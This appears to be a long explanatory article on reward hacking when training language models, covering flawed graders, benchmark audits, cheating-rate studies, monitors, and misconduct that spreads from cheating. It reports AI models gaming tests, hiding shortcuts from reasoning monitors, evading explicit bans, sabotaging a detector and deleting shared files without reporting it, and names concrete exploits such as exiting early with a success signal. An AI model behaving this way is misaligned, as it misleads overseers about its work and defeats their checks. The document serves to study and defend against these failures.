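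Interviewees also mentioned dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, probably because the model has less left to learn from it and the same computing could go to a harder task. The formula doesn't explain this threshold, since nearly every group at 70% contains both passes and failures, and the average size of the advantages is still 92% of its maximum, which comes at 50%.

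A fixed set of tasks therefore becomes outdated as the model improves. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since some of the 0% tasks become learnable after the model has trained on the others. Li and colleagues review environments that adjust their difficulty automatically during training. Developers can also train the model to imitate a good solution, which requires only one example and no variation between attempts.

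All these thresholds use the share of attempts that the grader accepts. This is the same as the model's success rate only if the grader makes no mistakes.

### Correct work that the grader rejects

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems, each with hidden tests, that developers long used to compare models. Three experts reviewed each problem before it was included. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each of these problems.

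The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need, and in 18.8%, they checked for features that the request hadn't mentioned. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share for the whole set is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, though, about 16% of the set would be faulty.

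In one task, models had to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the request, so a working solution failed if it used any other name. Another task came from a code change that fixed three bugs. The request described only one of them, so models that fixed that bug still failed the tests for the other two.

These problems were for evaluation, but developers make training tasks from public code in much the same way. The `get_annotation` tests would get through the SWE-rebench pipeline's check, because they failed before the original change added the function and passed afterwards.

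Suppose 20 of 64 attempts fix a bug, but only four happen to use the function name that the tests call. Those four get an advantage of about +3.9. The other 16 correct attempts get −0.26, the same as the 44 that didn't fix the bug. Training therefore makes most of the correct solutions less likely and teaches the model to guess the name.

A model may not have to guess at requirements that a request leaves unclear. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. Training on such a task would reward the model for remembering the published answer.

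### Cheating that the grader accepts

Graders can also be too lenient. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. Many had the same faults as tasks in the earlier benchmark, but for 9.4% of all tasks, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark.

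An incomplete solution may be an honest mistake, but a model can also get a high score without trying to do the task, for example by deleting a failing test or finding the published solution in the project's later history. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) describes a search for tasks that can be exploited this way, covering 1,860 command-line tasks and more than 40,000 attempts in which models were instructed to look for a way to cheat. It lists 331 tasks (18%) with a working exploit, and a later count from the same audit gives 409 (22%).

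How much an exploit harms training depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and uses an exploit successfully in another 10%, so the grader rewards 12% of attempts. In a group of 64 attempts, each rewarded attempt has an advantage of about +2.7, whether or not it is honest. Exploits are five times as common, so the total push towards cheating is five times as large as the push towards honest solutions.

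| Honest success | Successful exploits | Share of rewarded attempts that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 83% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 20% |

If training raises the exploit rate to 50% while honest success stays at 2%, the pass rate rises from 12% to 52%, which looks like a large improvement on a chart.

Difficulty calibration makes the problem worse because it leads developers to choose tasks that the model rarely solves. An impossible task with an exploit that works 3% of the time meets the minimum pass rate, while a sound task that the model solves legitimately 1% of the time falls below it.

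Some real results are close to the five-in-six example. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and had every attempt audited. Without instructions against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the tasks legitimately only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the rate of legitimate solutions, so up to about four in five of their passes involved cheating.

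### Rubrics scored by a judging model

Most office work can't be graded by running a test, so a second language model often judges whether an attempt meets each item in a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. Judging models can also assess qualities that tests miss. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees pointed out that many solutions may pass the same tests even though some are better engineered than others.

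A rubric that adds up points can go wrong in the same way as a driving reward. Suppose a rubric for a legal memo gives 4 points for the right conclusion and 1 point for each of six aspects of presentation. A polished memo with the wrong conclusion scores 6, while a correct memo that meets only one presentation criterion scores 5. The designer could give points only if the conclusion is right, but this makes the reward sparse, and on a hard question every answer in the group may score zero.

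Random errors in the judge's scores also cause problems. If 64 memos are equally good but the judge gives half of them 0.80 and the other half 0.81, GRPO treats the difference as if it were between success and failure, and the resulting update is pure noise. Rounding the scores to the nearest tenth would turn these into ties, but it would also hide small improvements.

There is good evidence that judging models can detect cheating that tests miss. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat by writing the expected answers into the program or editing the test files. It compared a judging model, extra tests hidden from the agents, and an alarm for edits to the test files. The judge was very good at identifying clear cases, and the extra tests added little.

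That result concerns a judge that checks finished work. When the judge's score becomes the reward, training favours whatever the judge accepts. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which models learned hacks too subtle for the judge to detect, or fooled the judge by impersonating it. Earlier work on rubrics found that the score can keep rising while quality falls, as it does with reward models trained on comparisons.

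Tests are usually better than a judge when they cover what the user wants, because they take little compute to run and persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. A judge is more useful as an addition to tests than as a replacement for them. When the work has no checkable answer, a judge may be the only option, and the developer then needs to keep comparing its scores with people's scores during training.

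### Rewards for intermediate steps

If a 20-step proof gets a single score at the end, an error at step 15 makes the whole proof count as a failure, and training makes the 14 correct steps before it less likely too. A *process reward model* scores each step separately, which gives the language model more information, much as a dense reward does for a robot.

Yang and colleagues describe two main sources for the scores. People can label each step, as they did for PRM800K, a large set of mathematical solutions. Or a program can have the model finish the solution several times from each step and record how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75.

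The automatic method saves human labour but uses a lot of computing. Labelling one 20-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 160 continuations. The scores are also imprecise. If the true chance of reaching the answer from a step is 50%, the standard error with eight continuations is about 18 percentage points. The scores also measure whether the model can reach the answer from a step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. A model may recover from an error, or fail after a correct step because the rest is too hard for it. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues review, found that these automatic labels were often worse than human ones and proposed filtering them by whether different methods agree.

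Step rewards can also repeat the mistake with the bicycle that went in circles. If the model earns a step's score every time it writes one, it can increase its return by adding trivial steps that are perfectly correct. Potential-based shaping suggests a better way to use the scores, which is to reward the *change* in the estimated chance of success:

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the level | Reward for the change |
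|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | | |
| Useful step | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Trivial step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Mistake | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The trivial step gets a reward of 0.75 under the first scheme and zero under the second. Without discounting, the changes add up to −0.50, which is the final result minus the chance of success at the start. As with other potential-based shaping, the ranking of attempts stays the same, but poor estimates can still slow learning.

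### Making a grader harder to cheat

One way to find faults in a grader before training on it is a *blind solve*, in which a person does the task from the request alone, without seeing the reference answer. If a competent person's solution fails, the grader may be too strict or the request too vague. Blind solves are especially useful for tasks that the model never passes, since a success shows that the task is possible. They are less useful for finding exploits, because the person isn't trying to cheat.

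Exploits are easier to find by reading what the model did in its high-scoring attempts, but 25,000 tasks with 64 attempts each produce 1.6 million attempts, too many for people to read. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI therefore used an automatic filter to select 286 suspicious tasks, then had AI agents and five engineers examine each one. The agents and engineers often agreed, but the engineers were more than twice as likely to name weak tests as the main problem, so relying on agents alone might miss many of the faults that let a model cheat.

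*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses past incidents to identify eight recurring flaws and turns them into a checklist for designers. The checklist helps against known kinds of cheating, but a model can also find new ones.

To look for those, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated both attacks on the grader and repairs to it. They first moved the grader to a separate workspace, so that the agent couldn't tamper with it, and copied over only the files the task was supposed to produce. One model, which could read the grader's code, then tried to get full marks without doing the task. When it succeeded, another model repaired the grader, and the attacks started again on the repaired version.

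A repair can easily make the grader too strict, so each repair had to pass three checks. A reviewer had to confirm that it hadn't changed what the task required, known honest solutions still had to pass, and a model had to solve the task again from the request alone.

Zeng and colleagues used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, for the repairs and tested the results against stronger ones. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 command-line tasks:

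| | Original grader | Separate workspace | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts that pass | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Attacks that succeed without help | 70% | 30% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeed with hints about known exploits | 95% | 18% | 5% |
| Attacks that succeed with the grader's code | 99% | 96% | 63% |

Separating the workspaces alone prevented more than half of the successful attacks made without help, and most of those that relied on known exploits. It hardly affected attackers who could read the grader's code. The repairs lowered these attackers' success rate too, but only to 63%.

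Another comparison shows that reducing one kind of grader error can increase the other. Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and repaired the grader once. With checks on the repair, the grader passed 94% of ordinary attempts, but attackers with the code succeeded 83% of the time. Without the checks, attackers succeeded 73% of the time, but the grader passed only 83% of ordinary attempts. Repeated repair reduced attackers' success below both rates and kept nearly all the honest passes.

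Across three benchmarks, Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks without help. After the repairs, 201 of these withstood three more attacks each. Some of the 201 are probably still exploitable, since an exploit that works one time in five has about an even chance of failing three times in a row. A model in training would make far more than three attempts, so it could find exploits that these attacks missed.

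Developers can also plant exploits. They leave something in the environment that an agent doesn't need to solve the task legitimately, such as a copy of the answers, and set up an automatic alert for when the agent opens it. This measures cheating without relying on anyone's judgement of a transcript, though it doesn't fix the grader.

### How often current models cheat

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used planted exploits to test five models in August. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and counted an attempt as a hack if the agent opened those files. They also varied the instructions, from no warning at all to an explicit ban on reading the folder:

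| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told there may be a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

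The second column shows the results when models were given a general warning not to cheat. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic case, because a developer can ask a model not to cheat but can't list exploits that nobody has found yet. With the warning, four of the models cheated about half as often as before, while Gemini cheated more. The models also cheated more on harder tasks, where exploits do the most damage in training.

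The alarm detects only the planted exploits, so Roth and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on all cheating. But it is debatable whether some of the hacks in the first column count as cheating, because the note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user so, and offered to start again without them. A model that ignores an explicit ban is much more clearly at fault. In one case, GLM-5.2 got around the ban by running the files, on the grounds that the instruction only mentioned reading them.

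Instructions had a similar effect in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Instructions can also encourage cheating. Vaid (2026) told agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round.

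The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched at the start of December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios, and each model attempts every version of them five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of files. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The table combines results from Gray Swan with others from the same test reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

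| Model | Average share of attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a cheating rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore explain the gap between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not the gap between 4% and 50%.

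Cheating rates from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in one, where the tests contradict the request and a model can pass only by cheating, but no model cheated on more than 2% of the tasks in the other, *EvilGenie*. The 13 models in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cheated between 0% and 13.9% of the time. We need results for old and new models on the same benchmark to know whether models are improving.

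peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, has a few. On a benchmark of planted exploits, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%).

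So part of Fable 5.2's low rate may come from recognising a test. It also exploited a real flaw in a task that contained no planted exploit. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a reason to distrust low rates on tests that models can easily recognise. Planted exploits may become less informative as models get better at spotting them.

### Confining what a model learns from cheating

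If a grader still has exploits, the developer can add a *monitor*, a program or judging model that checks each attempt for cheating, and penalise whatever it flags. Exploits that the monitor misses still earn reward. In the task with 2% honest successes and 10% exploits, suppose the monitor catches the obvious half of the exploits and misses the subtle half. Honest successes are still 2% of all attempts and rewarded exploits are 5%, so 71% of the rewarded attempts are cheats. Training then makes the subtle exploits more common, and the monitor stops finding any cheating. Discarding the flagged attempts instead of penalising them has the same weakness.

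Hu and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which adds a small set of extra parameters to the model before training. When the monitor flags an attempt, the update from that attempt can change only these parameters. The developer deletes them after training, which should remove much of what the model learned about cheating. Because the monitor's verdict isn't part of the reward, the model earns no extra reward by hiding its cheating.

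Deleting the extra parameters can also remove exploits that the monitor missed. A plausible reason is that obvious and subtle cheating are much alike, so once the extra parameters have learned to cheat, training on undetected cases changes the rest of the model less.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the full paper on the method, tests it on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. In settings where penalties had taught models to cheat undetected, GRAFT reduced or stopped the cheating, and the models still got better at the intended tasks. A larger test, on Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters), did not use reinforcement learning but trained the model to imitate recorded attempts by a stronger one. The monitors were also simple. A monitor that often flags honest work would cause problems for this method too, because the developer would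 delete some useful skills along with the cheating.

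## How optimising a flawed reward produces the wrong behaviour

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a computer game in which motorboats race round a course. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the team had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

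The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Circling earns more points than following the course if the targets reappear quickly enough. Suppose a boat that follows the course hits 30 targets in two minutes, while a boat circling in the lagoon hits three every ten seconds. The second boat finishes with 36 hits, 20% more than the first. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a guidance reward that changed which policy was best, the same fault that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles.

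An agent can also go in circles because it has learned badly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a boat race on a small grid without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto a reward tile and back off it, and continued even after writing in its reasoning that it was oscillating. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps, which earned more of the reward shown to the models, averaging 24.07 compared with 9.43. Unlike OpenAI's boat, whose circling outscored racing, GPT-5-mini had missed a better policy.

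Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on tasks from the same collection. Training raised the visible reward but widened the gap between it and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. The models were competent enough at the start to find a behaviour that earned reward, and they settled on it before trying the safer alternatives.

### Why more optimisation can make things worse

Suppose a boat-racing agent can learn only four policies. The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true value is the score the designer would give each policy after watching it.

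| Policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Wander along the course | 5 | 5 |
| Steer well | 8 | 7 |
| Steer well and hit more targets | 9 | 8 |
| Circle in the lagoon | 12 | 1 |

A weak optimiser that moves from the first policy to the second and then the third improves both proxy reward and true value. A stronger one finds the fourth policy, which gains 3 points of proxy reward but loses 7 points of true value.

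How much optimisation is too much depends on how hard the bad policy is to find. Suppose the optimiser draws policies at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It draws the first policy 60% of the time, the second 30%, the third 9.9% and the fourth 0.1%. The average results are:

| Policies tried | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
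| 1,000 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 12.0 | 1.0 |

The true value peaks at around 25 tries, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Reward models trained on human comparisons produce a curve of the same shape.

Testing the proxy on ordinary behaviour would not have revealed the problem. The proxy reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.97 across randomly drawn policies, because the lagoon policy appears only once in a thousand draws. An optimiser selects for high proxy reward, so it favours policies like this one even though a random sample is likely to miss them.

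The designer could stop after 25 tries, correct the proxy, or prevent the boat from leaving the course. The last option removes the fourth policy, and because the proxy ranks the other three correctly, any amount of optimisation is then safe. Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on both the reward and the policies the agent can reach.

### When no amount of optimisation can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with:

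J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward and a loss under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, though one may still treat two policies as equal when the other prefers one of them.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because the proxy leaves out a room but never reverses the owner's preferences. If the robot earns a reward only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because it earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have those two clean.

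Small changes in the true values can also make a proxy hackable. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This proxy is unhackable. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the robot still earns more for the attic and bedroom together than for the kitchen alone, but the owner would rather have the kitchen.

These robots either clean a room or don't. A *stochastic* policy makes some of its choices at random, as language models usually do when they pick tokens, and this makes unhackable proxies much rarer. Consider three policies that both rewards put in the same order:

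| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 5 | 5 |

The coin toss scores higher than B on the true reward and lower on the proxy, so the two rewards are hackable. To avoid this for every mixture of A and C, the proxy would have to put B exactly 40% of the way from A to C, as the true reward does. The same argument applies to every other policy, so the proxy has to reproduce all the true reward's relative gaps between policies.

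Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them values every policy equally, which makes it useless for training, or both rank all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or applying potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, but a useful reward that omits anything affecting the ranking can be hacked. The theorem also holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered.

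When the set of policies is finite, however, the designer can usually find a proxy that is simpler than the true reward and still unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original claim that such a proxy always exists. For example, if there are only two policies and their values differ, any proxy that ranks one above the other must either match the true reward's ranking or reverse it.

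The theorem means that a designer can't certify an imperfect reward as safe for every policy an agent might learn, however small the imperfection, but training on such a reward won't necessarily go wrong. A proxy counts as hackable even if it only misorders two policies that differ by a thousandth of a point, or undervalues some excellent policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A dishwashing reward would undervalue that policy, but training is very unlikely to find it.

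They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting standard "clearly too restrictive". The paper also raises a different problem with defining reward hacking. If the training reward never had much to do with the goal, a bad result is unsurprising and perhaps shouldn't be called hacking.

Skalse and colleagues nevertheless conclude that designers cannot safely optimise rewards learned from people. That conclusion goes further than their theorem, because 25 tries were safe in the boat example even though the proxy was hackable. Their practical advice is easier to accept. They recommend using a learned reward to find a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before anyone relies on it.

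### Failures that appear as agents improve

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out the first systematic experiments on when reward hacking occurs. They used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, with nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and scored the agents by the true rewards.

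The proxies had three kinds of error. *Misweighting* is another name for wrong weights. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. A *scope* error means that the proxy measures the right quantity in too few places. They made the agents' neural networks larger and recorded whether the true reward fell:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall? |
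|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed in place of journey time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
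| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused a fall, compared with four of the other five. Nine hand-picked cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a proxy with the wrong weights still includes everything that matters, so an agent that severely neglects one goal loses some reward.

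In the traffic task with speed as the proxy, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and never merged. A made-up example shows why stopping earns a higher proxy reward. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 might travel at 27 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 30 and the average speed is 28.5. Over 5.4 kilometres, merging gives everyone a journey of 200 seconds. Stopping cuts that to 180 seconds for 19 people, but if the last person takes an hour, the average journey rises to 351 seconds.

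Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. It is a problem for anyone who tests small agents before training large ones. In this task, speed and journey time improved together for the small agents because they weren't good enough to find the policy that improves speed but not journey time.

Making agents more capable in ways other than increasing their size also lowered the true reward. In the traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward. In Riverraid, larger networks did not lower the true reward under the misweighted proxy, but longer training did, after an early period in which both rewards rose. Some agents penalised for shooting also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, so they could survive without shooting.

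In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, even among attempts by the fully trained agents. This matches the boat example, where a correlation of 0.97 did not prevent the wrong behaviour.

Some of these results depend on which reward the researchers treated as the true one. In the insulin task, larger agents gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Many patients and doctors would prefer the safer treatment. In the epidemic task, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. The harm was a political cost that the proxy left out. The traffic result is more convincing because few people would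 want a car that never joins the road.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether detector programs could spot a bad policy without access to the true reward, by comparing the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector scored 89% on one traffic task and 45% on the epidemic task. Another scored 88% on the epidemic task and 57% on a different traffic task. A designer who didn't know what kind of failure to expect would have had trouble choosing between them.

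These agents were very small by current standards. Greater capability also doesn't always bring more reward hacking, since the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do less of it than many weaker ones. Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward fixed and changed only the agent, whereas developers improve their graders and training as well as their models.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

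In October 2026, Google described a case in which penalising a discovered hack made hacking harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that the company had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, to find out how an attempt earned its score.

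According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features typical of hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

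If the 26% means that the model took 26% more shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 888 | 801 |
| Shortcuts it didn't mention | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%, which cannot explain most of the 61% fall in hacking-related terms. The model may have used fewer of these terms each time it mentioned a shortcut, or stopped discussing shortcuts it considered and rejected. Someone who tracked only these terms would have concluded that the training was working very well.

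The penalty works the same way as a monitor that catches only obvious exploits. It lowers the scores of attempts in which the model says it is taking a shortcut, so training favours attempts in which it takes one without saying so, even if the model has no intention of hiding anything.

The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run that Google examined, the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

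### When reward hacking spreads to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic published evidence that a model learning to cheat on programming tests can learn something broader than a trick for passing them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One cheat was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests could fail.

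At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing code checks, in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was.

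After ordinary safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

It worked better to add a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model cheated as much as before, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The grader, rewards and cheats were the same in both cases, so what the model learned depended on whether cheating was presented as acceptable, as well as on what earned reward.

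Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests a way to understand this result. Rewarding an action makes a model better at it, but also strengthens whatever motivation led to it, and that motivation can carry over to other tasks. In the text that language models learn from, people who cheat against instructions often do other bad things too, so rewarding forbidden cheating may strengthen a more general disposition to misbehave. If the instructions permit the cheating, it is closer to following directions, and the model has less misconduct to generalise from.

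The study shows that this kind of spread can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers taught the model about the cheats in advance and chose tasks where those cheats would work. Inoculation leaves the original fault in place, since a model that cheats with permission still produces code that doesn't work.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model could also learn *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader rewards and acting on it. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people often confuse this with reward hacking, and that either can occur without the other. The circling boat was reward hacking, but it could not seek reward because it had no concept of one. A model that considers faking a test result, decides that the grader would probably notice, and does the work properly is seeking reward without hacking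 anything.

One way to distinguish the two is to change what earns reward and see whether behaviour changes before any further reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had moved the points from the targets to the finish line, the trained boat would have kept circling until further training under the new rule changed its behaviour, whereas a reward-seeker told about the change would have started racing at once.

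Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, used this idea on language models. They could not simply tell a model what its grader liked, because models can be suspicious of claims in a prompt. Instead, they trained two copies of it on invented articles, papers and textbook passages. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred Python code written in a compact style called list comprehensions, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents gave the opposite preferences. Then they measured:

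grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sides with the user has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap near zero. The conflict between grader and user matters because, if the documents covered only the grader's taste, a model might follow it because it assumed users shared it, or because the documents had brought comprehensions to its attention.

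They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capability training, without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, often against the stated wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed small throughout, so reinforcement learning hadn't just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

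The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The early version of o3 behaved similarly under both beliefs, while the late version kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify records for a regulator, gave similar results. This is a problem for safety testing, because such a model may behave honestly only while it believes someone is grading honesty.

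Højmark and colleagues tested the measurement on models whose dispositions were already known. A model that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. On short programming tasks, each model trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership showed the largest gap for the party it was trained to flatter.

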